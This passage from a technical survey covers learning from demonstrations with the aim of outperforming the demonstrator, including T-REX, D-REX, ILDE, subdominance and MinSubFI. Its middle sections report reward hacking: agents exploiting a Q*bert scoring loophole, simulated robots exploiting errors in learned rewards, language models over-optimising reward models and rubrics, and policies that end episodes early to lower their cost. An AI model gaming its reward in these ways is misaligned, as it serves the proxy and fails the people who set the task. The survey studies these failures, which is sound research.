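Here ρ_E and ρ_π are the frequencies with which the demonstrator and the learner take that action in that state. If the demonstrator takes an action three times as often as the learner, the reward for that action is 3k/4, and the learner starts taking it more. Once the frequencies are equal everywhere, the reward is k/2 everywhere and the learner cannot gain by changing. With only this ranking, the game is therefore another form of matching. Sikchi and colleagues prove a bound that, like Abbeel and Ng's, limits both how far the learner's return can fall below the demonstrator's and how far it can rise above it.

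The policy and the reward network play a Stackelberg game, in which one player leads and the other follows. The leader chooses its move assuming that the follower will respond as well as it can. If the policy leads, the reward network trains almost to completion on the policy's latest behaviour, and then the policy takes a few small steps. If the reward network leads, it changes slowly because it has to fit rankings of all the learner's earlier behaviour. In a test with Hopper, the policy-led version adapted faster when the demonstrator switched to hopping backwards, while the reward-led version did so when the robot became 20% heavier.

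A learner that only matches demonstrations learns what success looks like, but not which of two failures is closer to it. Additional rankings can supply that information. It matters when success is rare, as it was in two of the tasks (turning a pen in a robot hand and opening a door). Sikchi and colleagues' learner saw only the states the demonstrator passed through, not its actions, and earlier methods of that kind failed on both tasks however many demonstrations they received. Their learner solved both when it was also given a ranking of ten recordings from another agent's training. Rankings alone were not enough, since T-REX, which used rankings with the demonstrator at the top, did not come close to the demonstrator's performance.

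To make that ranking, however, Sikchi and colleagues used the true reward. They also always placed the demonstrator at the top, so the learner never had a target above k. T-REX's loss, by contrast, allows totals to keep growing past the best recording. The scores are consistent with this difference: on five simulated running tasks with fully trained demonstrators, the two versions of the method reached between 87% and 101% of the demonstrator's score from a single recording. These results are good evidence that rankings help a learner match a demonstrator, but almost no evidence that it can outperform one.

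### Rewarding the learner for novelty

A learner can also leave the demonstrator behind if it gets a reward for going somewhere new. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, built this into a method called ILDE (Imitation Learning with Double Exploration). Its learner minimises

max over rewards r [ demonstrator's value − learner's value ] − λ · novelty

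Without the last term, this is moment matching, and the learner does best by copying the demonstrator. The last term rewards the learner for matching somewhat less closely in exchange for novelty, at a rate set by λ.

Zhao and colleagues measure novelty with a model trained on the demonstrations to predict the next state, and the learner receives more reward where the prediction is wrong. This novelty term pushes the learner away from the demonstrations, against the matching term, which pulls it towards them. A further bonus rewards states unlike the others the learner has recently visited.

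Zhao and colleagues prove that a version of the method approaches the best policy for their own objective, but they only conjecture that this policy will beat the demonstrator on the true reward. They add that the proof doesn't directly apply to the version they tested.

That test used six Atari games. The demonstrator was a PPO agent trained on the true score, and the learner saw only the equivalent of 10% of one life in each game. The table shows the average score as a multiple of the demonstrator's for different combinations of the three rewards.

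| What the learner was rewarded for | Score relative to demonstrator | Games in which it beat the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (VAIL, a variant of GAIL) | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Matching and visiting unusual states | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Matching and novelty | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Novelty (GIRIL, an earlier method) | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Novelty and visiting unusual states | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three (ILDE) | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

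ILDE averaged 5.33, far above the 0.37 for matching, but most of the gain came from novelty. Removing the matching reward from ILDE lowered its average only to 4.71. Novelty alone averaged 4.87, and adding a matching reward lowered that to 3.50. The results also varied widely between training runs. In Q\*bert, ILDE averaged 70,566 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 75,310. In StarGunner, it averaged 25,361 against the demonstrator's 22,495, with a standard deviation of 38,557, so its lead there could easily be luck, as could the difference between 5.33 and 4.71.

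Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE works partly because Atari games reward players for seeking novelty. A player who keeps reaching new screens is usually scoring points. On four simulated robot tasks, where this is less true, ILDE's advantage over the other methods was smaller. On one of those tasks, it scored 998, compared with 997 for novelty alone.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a testbed built on more complex video games, supports the same conclusion. It notes that curiosity can replace the game score entirely in simpler settings such as Atari, but isn't enough on its own to finish the Game Boy games. The researchers instead use curiosity to search for interesting moments, from which they extract lessons about how each game works. Atari is therefore a poor test of whether a learner has understood its demonstrator, because a learner that ignores the demonstrator can also do well.

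### Successors since 2025

*PROF* (2025) also ranks recordings by noise, but it does so to choose among candidate reward functions written as code with the help of a language model. It makes noisy copies of expert recordings and prefers the reward function under which the experts most often outscore both the copies and a collection of other recordings. It adds no noise to the last step of each recording, because that step often determines whether the attempt succeeded, and changing it could turn a failure into a success. *PROF* assumes that the demonstrators are experts and looks for a reward function consistent with that assumption, whereas D-REX used noise to outperform the demonstrators.

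In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) model each of several demonstrators as a mixture of two policies. Some of the demonstrator's recorded actions come from an optimal policy and the rest from a poor one. The proportions differ between demonstrators, and the learner does not know them.

The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced a given action. Suppose two demonstrators provide equal amounts of data, and 80% of the first one's actions are optimal but only 30% of the second's are. An action that only the optimal policy takes comes from the first demonstrator about 73% of the time (0.8 out of 1.1), and an action that only the poor policy takes comes from the first about 22% of the time (0.2 out of 0.9). The demonstrator's identity is therefore evidence of how good an action is. The method alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating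 each demonstrator's share of optimal actions, then trains a policy in the environment with the scores as its reward.

The data alone can't determine which of the two policies is the good one, because shares of 20% and 70%, with the labels swapped, fit the same recordings equally well. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert about at least one action, and a single answer can be enough. The sign assumption in Syed and Schapire's game rules out the same reversal.

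In one test, between 5% and 15% of each demonstrator's actions were optimal. Pan and colleagues report results comparable to those of methods trained only on the optimal part of the data. Such a learner far outperforms all of its demonstrators, but it does so by finding the good behaviour scattered through their recordings. T-REX and D-REX attempted the harder task of inferring behaviour better than any in the recordings.

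### Half-trained agents as stand-ins for people

A half-trained agent is a convenient demonstrator because it can produce as many recordings as an experiment needs, at any level of skill. Researchers also know its true reward, so they can check whether the learner did better. In the T-REX and D-REX experiments, such agents made it possible to compare the learned reward with the true one on behaviour far better than the demonstrations. Researchers can't make this comparison directly when the demonstrators are humans whose goals are unknown.

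The same convenience makes the task easier than it would be with human demonstrators. Because the agent's training was stopped early, there is always room for improvement, and the learner can outperform the agent using the same kind of algorithm and plenty of practice (50 million frames per Atari game for D-REX). A skilled human driver may leave little room for improvement, and there is no easy way to practise with a real car.

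An agent that hasn't finished training also tends to make mistakes that look like noise, which suits D-REX, but human mistakes are often habits. If a driver always brakes too late, the clone will too. Random actions disrupt this habit along with everything else, so late braking becomes rarer as the noise increases, and D-REX will count it as something the driver wanted. Someone who recognises late braking as a fault could correct this by ranking drives, but the drives would have to include some with the fault and some without it.

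The researchers also know that the agent's goal is the game score, because they trained it on nothing else, and they judge the learner by the same score. People may play to explore or enjoy themselves, so a learner could beat their score without having understood what they were trying to do. Brown and colleagues also ran T-REX on recordings of novice human players, and it beat the best of them in some games but not in others.

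## Tests of why learned rewards fail when they are optimised

To outperform a demonstrator, a policy usually has to reach states that the recordings don't cover, where nobody has tested the learned reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can predict well on its training data and still fail when a policy maximises it, because the policy changes which situations come up.

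Optimisation also steers the policy towards the reward's errors. Suppose a learner can choose among 1,000 behaviours, each truly worth between 0 and 10. The learned reward is exact for 999 of them but gives 12 to the last one, which is worth only 1. It still ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly, because only 0.2% of pairs include the bad behaviour, but a learner that picks the highest score will always pick that behaviour.

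High accuracy on comparisons therefore doesn't satisfy Brown and colleagues' condition for beating the demonstrator, which depends on the largest reward error in any state.

### The Q\*bert loophole

In Q\*bert, D-REX averaged 22,544 points, against 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole that allows nearly infinite points. T-REX's agent had earlier averaged 32,345.8 by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge of the board, which may be the same loophole. Brown and colleagues had not seen this trick in any demonstration.

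Agents trained directly on the game score had already found such a trick. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that jumped off a platform when the enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, and the points for the kill earned back the lost life, so the agent could repeat the cycle. Another agent triggered a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it almost a million points.

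D-REX clearly outperformed its demonstrator on the game score, which was the only goal in the demonstrator's training. The loophole is a flaw in the game's scoring, not something the learned reward introduced. Still, a person who wanted to see the levels completed wouldn't call this better play.

The score is weak evidence that D-REX inferred the demonstrator's goal. Repeating the cycle keeps the game going, so any reward for survival might favour it. That could explain why a constant reward also did so well in Q\*bert.

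T-REX's results suggest the same. In three games, Q\*bert, Pong and Hero, its learned reward tracked the true score poorly when play was better than the demonstrations. The agent still made an enormous gain in Q\*bert. In Pong, the reward favoured long games without a clear winner, and the agent beat the best demonstration by four points. In Hero, the agent scored nothing. When the learned reward was poor, the agent's score depended largely on which behaviour the game happened to give points for.

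### A controlled study of reward misidentification

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests this failure in settings where the true reward is known. It uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low test error but produces a bad policy. A common cause is causal confusion, in which the learned reward relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour.

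Tien and colleagues' three main tasks used simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained a policy on the true reward and recorded it with six levels of random noise, from none to completely random. They compared all 52,326 pairs of 324 recordings, using the true reward to label the better one in each pair. A neural network learned a reward from these labels, and they then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

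The recordings included the fully trained policy without noise, so the learner didn't have to exceed anything it had seen. This should have made the test easier than beating a demonstrator. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
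|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the bad policy had a higher learned return than the good one. This rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning simply failed to find a good policy.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun far faster than it ever had in the training data, where fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward. In most Feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head.

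#### What made it better or worse

Irrelevant inputs caused much of the failure in Reacher. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the network also received joint angles, speeds and the target's coordinates. Performance improved almost proportionally as Tien and colleagues removed these extra inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading feature there, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was also relevant to the task.

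Noise in the preferences made policies worse without lowering test accuracy much. One simulated user, whose choices were slightly random, mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7 even though the success rate rose.

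Larger networks helped consistently only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In one comparison, a larger network's reward was closer than a smaller network's to the true reward on the training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it in the states the policy reached (0.707 against 0.598).

Missing information caused more failures. In a version of Feeding where the learned reward had led to 97% success, hiding the food from the reward network cut success to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward still reached 99% without seeing the food. The robot trained on the learned reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

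Results on Itch Scratching improved sharply when the researchers gave the network a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched. The network already had all the measurements needed to compute this feature.

HalfCheetah was a partial exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as a direct input. With enough comparisons, the learned reward no longer clearly favoured the worse policy, and Tien and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall mostly to reinforcement learning. This may help explain why T-REX and D-REX did well with the same robot.

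The study used artificial preferences and averaged only three training runs per result. But people judge less consistently than a program does, so human preferences would probably not have made these tasks easier.

### Ships and language models

Rewards learned from real recordings can fail in the same way. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (*Does Latent Context Help?*, 2026) learned rewards from 3,186 Arctic voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers, then froze each reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. One reward was a weighted sum of 20 features, such as ice, waves and the direction of the goal. The share of trips in which its agent reached the destination peaked at 38.5%, then fell to 17.5% because the agent had learned to loiter in areas with high reward.

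Agents trained on two neural-network rewards reached the destination about 59% of the time, and agents trained on a third version reached it 81% of the time. When a planning method generated complete routes from each reward, the weighted sum gave the most realistic routes, while the first two neural-network rewards gave routes 12 to 14 times too long. Someone judging the rewards by these routes would therefore have chosen the weighted sum, which a new agent exploited. The study had no true reward for the captains, so it tested whether a reward still works when an agent optimises it, not whether an agent can outperform a captain.

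Language model developers learn rewards from people's comparisons of answers, much as T-REX learns from ranked play. To study over-optimisation, researchers also track a "gold" score, a separate evaluation not used in training. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of how far the model is allowed to move from its starting point. Past some distance, the gold score falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

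*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near training step 240. By step 600, the rubric reward had reached 72%, but the gold score had fallen to about 28%. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Better reward models can still fail when they are optimised. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before giving a score beat simpler ones on validation tests, but that this advantage often reverses once a policy trains against them.

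Some errors in a learned reward are harmless, because an error's effect depends on which behaviours it favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This reward still ranks all the answers correctly, so using it to choose the best of many does no harm. The same constant added at every step of a game would matter, because it would reward the agent for making the game last.

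### What the remedies cost

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two are forms of pessimism, which lowers the reward where the models disagree.

Suppose three models all score a familiar behaviour 5, and score a new one 9, 8 and 2. The new behaviour averages 6.3, so a learner that uses the average switches to it. A pessimistic learner, which uses the lowest score, stays with the familiar behaviour. This avoids a loss of 3 if the new behaviour is really worth 2, but gives up a gain of 3 if it is worth 8. Models disagree most about unfamiliar behaviour, which is also where a learner would have to look to improve on the demonstrator.

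Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even members with different initial training share some failures. In Feeding, every network trained on spoons that approached from the front could make the same mistake. T-REX averaged five networks for its robots and still did worse than the demonstrator in one of the Ant tests.

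Another form of pessimism penalises unfamiliar behaviour directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that this helps when choosing the best of several answers, but only in a deliberately simplified setting. Such a penalty would presumably have removed most of ILDE's gains on Atari, which came from rewarding novelty.

Developers can also penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point or from the training data. *PIRA* (2025) observes that such limits often leave part of a model's potential unused. When Tien and colleagues penalised departures from the training data, performance got worse because the policy also exploited errors in the classifier that measured the departure. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports more reward hacking after more cautious initial training, but covers only three settings.

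Collecting fresh comparisons sacrifices less potential improvement, because it tests the reward on the outputs the policy now produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and optimising a small language model. A much larger reward model replaced human judges and provided the gold score. After one round, policies that moved far from the starting model had negative gold scores. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from the original model each time, the gold scores of such policies stayed positive. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked best, but the gains levelled off after three rounds.

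Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation. The method also needs a judge who can recognise when behaviour is better than the demonstrator's.

Tien and colleagues had less success with fresh comparisons. They added ten new recordings in each of 50 rounds, but the policy remained poor. They kept adjusting the same reward network and policy, while Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model each round. This might explain the difference in results, but the tasks and models differed too.

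*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) collects new demonstrations instead. The method first tries each available environment, then chooses those that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. It needs fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that works in new environments. But it requires expert demonstrators, so it is less useful when only poor ones are available.

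### Noticing a wrong sign or a wrong learned reward

A wrong sign chosen by a designer is usually easier to notice before deployment than an error in a learned reward, because another person can check a short feature list. The computed game value won't reveal the mistake, but a simulated drive probably will, since a car rewarded for collisions will try to hit other cars on ordinary roads.

Errors in a learned reward are hard to spot because the reward is spread over thousands of network weights and is usually tested on comparisons from the same source as the training data. In the Feeding task, the learned reward correctly rises as the spoon approaches the mouth, but it keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth, when it should fall. The usual test can miss this sign error because few recordings include spoon positions behind the mouth. Tien and colleagues found it by watching the optimised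 policy and measuring how the reward responded to each input. Watching the policy in simulation is a sensible check for both kinds of mistake, but it can reveal only problems that occur in the simulated situations.

Designers also make mistakes that are harder to spot than a wrong sign. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of rewarding cars for their average speed. The sign is right, since faster traffic is better, but the reward can lead cars to block motorway on-ramps.

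The method keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction from comparisons between the optimised policy and a reference policy. At first, the correction mostly lowers rewards that are too high. On tasks known for reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, if the designer undervalued something good that neither policy does, the comparisons won't reveal the error, and the learner may miss that improvement.

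## Human demonstrators and policies meant to beat every demonstration

Syed and Schapire's game compares the learner with the average demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a poor standard when people of very different skill demonstrate the same task. Bad demonstrations make the average easier to beat and also change which trade-off the learner makes.

Suppose driving is judged on two measures, trip time and time spent too close to other cars, and lower is better on both. The car can follow any policy on the line from (4,13) to (14,3), where the two measures add up to 17. Two good drivers have recorded drives that score (9,12) and (11,10), for an average of (10,11). The game's solution is the policy that maximizes the smaller of its two leads over that average. This policy is (8,9), which leads the average by 2 on each measure and is better than both drivers on both.

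Adding a terrible driver at (37,14) moves the average to (19,12). The game's solution is then (12,5), which beats the average by 7 on each coordinate. The guaranteed margin has more than tripled, but the car is now slower than both good drivers.

Ziebart and colleagues aim instead for a policy that Pareto-dominates every demonstration, so it is no worse for any demonstrator, whatever non-negative weights each one places on the features. This guarantee requires the sign of each feature to be right for every demonstrator. For example, a driver who follows lorries closely to save fuel would lose some of that saving under a policy that keeps its distance.

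The aim also avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because the method needs no theory of how people make mistakes. It still needs a list of features and their signs, as the 2007 game did.

### Subdominance

Usually no policy dominates every demonstration, so the learner needs a way to measure how close it has come. Ziebart and colleagues call their measure subdominance. For a policy π and a demonstration d it is

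subdom(π, d) = Σₖ max(0, αₖ [fₖ(π) − fₖ(d)] + 1)

Here fₖ is the total of cost feature k, and αₖ is a positive number that sets how steeply the penalty rises. A feature adds nothing once the policy beats the demonstration on it by a margin of 1/αₖ. (In other versions, the largest penalty replaces the sum, or ratios replace the differences.)

With both α's set to 1/2, the policy avoids a penalty only if each of its costs is at least 2 lower than the demonstration's. The table gives the subdominance of the two policies from the example.

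| Driver | Costs | Policy at (8,9) | Policy at (12,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good driver | (9,12) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Second good driver | (11,10) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Terrible driver | (37,14) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The policy at (8,9) beats the first driver's time by only 1, so its penalty there is 0.5 × (8 − 9) + 1 = 0.5. It beats that driver's other cost by 3, so it has no penalty there. The terrible driver adds nothing to either column, and would still add nothing if its costs were (370,140). The average penalty is lowest for the policies on the line from (7,10) to (9,8), which are the ones that dominate both good drivers.

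The two good drivers are what Ziebart and colleagues call support vectors. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it. A bad demonstration is not a support vector because it is easy to beat by the full margin, so nobody has to identify it as bad.

A policy that is worse than a demonstration on any feature has a subdominance greater than 1 for that demonstration. The average subdominance is therefore never smaller than the share of demonstrations that the policy fails to dominate. Subdominance is also much easier for a program to reduce than that share, because it changes gradually as the policy changes, while the share changes in jumps.

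#### What subdominance has to do with the worst case

Ziebart and colleagues prove that, without the margin (the "+ 1" in the formula), subdominance equals a worst-case loss. An adversary picks a weight between 0 and αₖ for each feature, and subdominance is the largest amount by which the policy's weighted feature total can exceed the demonstration's. This holds because the adversary does best by giving full weight to the features on which the policy is worse and no weight to the others. The policy at (12,5) is 3 slower than the first good driver, so it can lose by at most 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

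This adversary is similar to Syed and Schapire's, which picks a single set of weights and applies it to the average. But this one can pick new weights for every recording, so a large win over a bad driver can't make up for a loss to a good one.

A second theorem concerns the distance between a policy and a demonstration, defined as the sum of the absolute differences between them, weighted by αₖ. This distance equals the demonstration's extra cost under those weights plus twice the subdominance. For the policy at (12,5) and the first good driver, the distance is 5, the demonstration's extra cost is 2 and the subdominance is 1.5. Matching demonstrations means shrinking the whole distance. But a bad demonstration should cost much more than the policy, so Ziebart and colleagues leave out the extra cost and minimise only the subdominance.

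### The algorithm and its guarantee

The method learns one set of weights w for planning, along with the α's. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the behaviour with the lowest cost under the current weights.
2. For each feature, find the support vectors, which are the demonstrations that this behaviour doesn't beat by more than the margin.
3. Raise αₖ for each support vector that the behaviour beats on feature k, and lower it for each one that beats the behaviour.
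4. Multiply wₖ by exp(η αₖ) for each support vector, where η is a small step size.

The last step gives more weight to features on which demonstrations are hard to beat. MWAL set its weights in a similar way, but used only the learner's margin over the demonstrations' average.

The number of support vectors also limits how often the policy should fail to dominate new demonstrations. If S of the N training demonstrations are support vectors, the policy dominates on average at least a share 1 − S/N of new ones from the same population. The reason is that if we remove a demonstration that isn't a support vector and train again, the policy stays the same and still dominates the removed demonstration. It can fail only when the removed demonstration is one of the S support vectors. The bound is 80% with 20 support vectors among 100 recordings, but only a third in the three-driver example.

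Another bound uses the mean m and standard deviation σ of the subdominance over the training demonstrations, provided m is below 1. The share dominated is then at least

1 − 1/N − (N² − 1)/N² · σ²/(1 − m)²

With 100 demonstrations, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this gives about 85%.

Neither bound guarantees a high share in advance. If skilled people make very different trade-offs, nearly all of them become support vectors and the first bound guarantees almost nothing. The theory also assumes that someone supplies the features. In the main version, the environment must be predictable, and the learner must know or be able to simulate how it responds.

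### Twenty people and a cursor

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of people. They note that earlier work on demonstrations of varying quality had relied almost entirely on computer-generated ones. Twenty people each did 300 pointing tasks, moving a computer cursor to a circle at least 200 pixels away. The circle's radius was 10, 20 or 40 pixels, and the software recorded the cursor's position 100 times a second. The researchers trained on 200 tasks and kept 100 for testing.

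The squared distance from the target, the squared speed and the squared acceleration were each summed over the movement, separately along the direct line to the target and sideways, giving six cost features. Rushing lowers the distance cost, because the cursor spends less time far from the target, but raises the speed cost.

The comparison method was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart had helped to develop. It assumes that the probability of a person making a movement falls exponentially with the movement's cost, and it looks for the weights that make the recordings most probable. A few terrible recordings can change those weights a lot, because the weights have to account for those movements too. For the test, the researchers computed the lowest-cost movement under the learned weights.

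The subdominance method dominated 78% of the held-out demonstrations, and the maximum-entropy method dominated 50%. Ziebart and colleagues then helped the maximum-entropy method by removing the slowest recordings of each task from its training data. Its result rose to at most 72%, most steeply over the first few removals.

The same cleaning made the subdominance method slightly worse at each step, because it removed support vectors that resembled some of the test recordings. Once at least 70% of the training recordings had been removed, the maximum-entropy method outperformed it on the full test set, though it never reached 78%. When the researchers cleaned the test data in the same way, subdominance stayed ahead throughout. Subdominance also lost less from training on a single task instead of 200, which raised the cost of its movements by 1.03% on average, compared with 3.68% for the maximum-entropy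 method.

This is good evidence that a policy can beat most of a group of real people on every listed feature at once. But pointing suits a computer unusually well. A program can move in a straight line, so it easily wins on the three sideways features, and Ziebart and colleagues observe that a lower speed cost often brings a lower acceleration cost with it. That leaves mainly a trade-off between distance and speed along the line. People also need time to react. The researchers cut out the stationary start of each recording, but they think some small movements from before the person had responded may remain, which would add to the human's distance cost.

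The held-out tasks came from the same 20 people, too, so the 78% doesn't tell us how the policy would do against somebody new.

### Learning without computing the optimum

The first step of the algorithm is impractical for most robots and games, though it is easy for a cursor. The 2025 follow-up, *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, replaces that step with trial and error. A neural network acts, the program compares the network's run with the demonstrations, and PPO updates the network using the negative of the subdominance as the reward. The method, called MinSubFI, does not require working out a single cost function and optimising it.

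The title refers to Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, in which people facing a hard decision settle for an acceptable option instead of searching for the best. A novice may be content to land a spacecraft slowly and jerkily as long as it doesn't crash. If a demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, anything that dominates it is also acceptable, again assuming the features and signs are right.

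The researchers tried five variants:

- The online variant practises in the environment.
- The offline variant uses only the recordings, giving more influence to recorded runs that the current policy would be likely to produce.
- Two snippet variants compare short stretches of behaviour, so that a good stretch can still teach something even if the rest of the run was poor. One uses fixed stretches and the other searches for the most useful pairs.
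- The last variant learns three cost features of its own from comparisons between acceptable and unacceptable demonstrations, which is extra information that the others don't need.

#### Machine-made demonstrations

The demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks were 100 recorded runs of a mediocre PPO agent. The online variant scored above the average demonstration on all five tasks but beat the best demonstration on only two, as did GAIL. Those two were balancing a pole on a cart, where the best demonstration scored 194 out of a possible 200, and HalfCheetah, where the online variant scored 1,591 and the best demonstration 1,483.

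On the other three tasks, no method matched the best demonstration. The highest score any method reached on Hopper was 2,657, from a version of T-REX that used MinSubFI's hand-chosen features, while the best demonstration scored 3,441. On a two-legged walker, the variant with learned features did best of the methods with 2,592, while the best demonstration scored 4,293.

MinSubFI was fairly robust to bad data. When the best 10% to 40% of the demonstrations were removed, it was generally more robust than T-REX, except on HalfCheetah.

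#### Human demonstrations

Lunar lander is a small game where the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The maximum score in the researchers' version is about 310. Besides the machine-made runs, they collected 100 from non-expert human players using a game controller's joysticks. Each learned score in the table is an average over three training runs. AIRL is a method related to GAIL that also tries to recover a reward.

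| Policy or demonstrations | Score, machine-made data | Score, human data |
|---|---|---|
| Average demonstration | 113 | 173 |
| Best demonstration | 284 | 303 |
| Behavioural cloning | 164 | −75 |
| T-REX | −171 | −569 |
| T-REX with hand-chosen features | 195 | −310 |
| AIRL | −416 | −197 |
| GAIL | 256 | −254 |
| MinSubFI, offline | 268 | −25 |
| MinSubFI, online | 268 | 193 |
| MinSubFI, fixed snippets | 268 | 6 |
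| MinSubFI, chosen snippets | 266 | −76 |
| MinSubFI, learned features | −269 | −487 |

Seven of the ten learned policies beat the average demonstration when the demonstrations were machine-made, but only the online variant did when they were human, by 20 points. That lead could be partly due to chance, because the human scores had a standard deviation of 118, which gives their average a standard error of about 12 even if it covers all 100 recordings. The online variant also scored 110 points below the best human run.

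The people were better players than the agent, so the score to beat was higher, but this explains little of the change, because GAIL's score dropped by 510 points and behavioural cloning's by 239. The researchers point out that human recordings often mix several ways of doing a task and contain irregular errors. A PPO agent's recordings may also be easier for another PPO agent to learn from. However, the human experiment used a version of the game with continuous controls, so the demonstrators may not be the only difference between the two columns.

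This was one small game with three training runs per method, and the researchers did little tuning. Still, the result suggests that a method that comfortably outperforms a half-trained agent, as in the earlier simulations, may fail completely when people provide the demonstrations.

#### The highest acceptance and a terrible score

MinSubFI mainly aims to dominate demonstrations, so its evaluation also measured how often each policy did so. The evaluation divided this rate by the rate at which a randomly chosen demonstration dominates others. A ratio of 1 means the policy is as widely acceptable, by this standard, as a typical demonstration. The ratio doesn't show the rate itself. If a typical demonstration dominates 10% of the others, a policy with a ratio of 2 dominates only 20% of demonstrations.

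On the machine-made lunar-lander data, choosing the policy with the highest acceptance ratio would have meant choosing one of the worst. The variant with learned features had the highest ratio, 2.24, but its average score was −269, below the worst demonstration's −196. The offline variant scored 268 with a ratio of only 0.49, and GAIL scored 256 with a ratio of 0.00.

The ratio uses features the researchers chose by hand, so the learned features can't be the whole explanation. The hand-chosen costs are the squares of the lander's position, speed, angle and rate of turning, added up over the run. None of them measures whether the lander landed safely. They also grow with every step, so they have less time to build up in a run that ends early.

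The researchers describe this problem and give an example with a single cost feature, equal to 10 in every state except a successful end. A demonstration that needs four steps before succeeding has a total cost of 40, a slower success has 60, and a run that fails in its third state has 30, so the failed run dominates the demonstration. They found that policies trained from a random start sometimes learned to end episodes early in this way. To prevent this, they padded short runs to a fixed length with extra cost. They don't say that this happened to the variant with learned features, but it would fit that variant's high acceptance and low score.

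The dominance theorem guarantees a lower true cost only if the true cost increases with the listed features and depends on nothing else. Syed and Schapire's guarantee accounts for the same gap between features and true cost with the representation error ε_R. The lunar lander result doesn't contradict the theorem, because a person who watched the spacecraft crash would not find the landing acceptable, however low its total of squared angles. The researchers suggest that their results with learned features are some evidence that the learner needn't know which features the demonstrator cares about. The walker results support this, since the same variant had both a high ratio and the best score, but lunar lander shows that a high ratio can be badly misleading.

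### Decisions about income and reoffending

In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) apply the same measure to a task without any movement, making decisions about people. Common definitions of fairness conflict with one another, so a designer normally has to decide how much each one matters. Memarrast and colleagues avoid this by seeking a classifier that outperforms human decisions on all the chosen costs at once. They used four costs: the error rate and the differences between groups in how often people receive a positive decision, how often the decision is wrong for people with the same true outcome, and how reliable a given decision is.

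They used two standard datasets, one for predicting which households earn more than $50,000 a year and the other for predicting which defendants will reoffend. They produced 50 sets of reference decisions for each dataset. Their classifier dominated 96% to 100% of these, depending on the dataset and whether they had added random errors to the data behind the reference decisions.

Those decisions came from existing fairness programs, not humans, and each program was trained on half of the data available to the new classifier. The new classifier could also compare its predictions with the correct labels during training, which is a large advantage over copying decisions alone. On the reoffending data without added errors, two existing methods also dominated 100% of the reference decisions, so that test could hardly distinguish the new method from older ones. The new method did stand out on the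 income data without added errors, where the best alternative dominated 42%.

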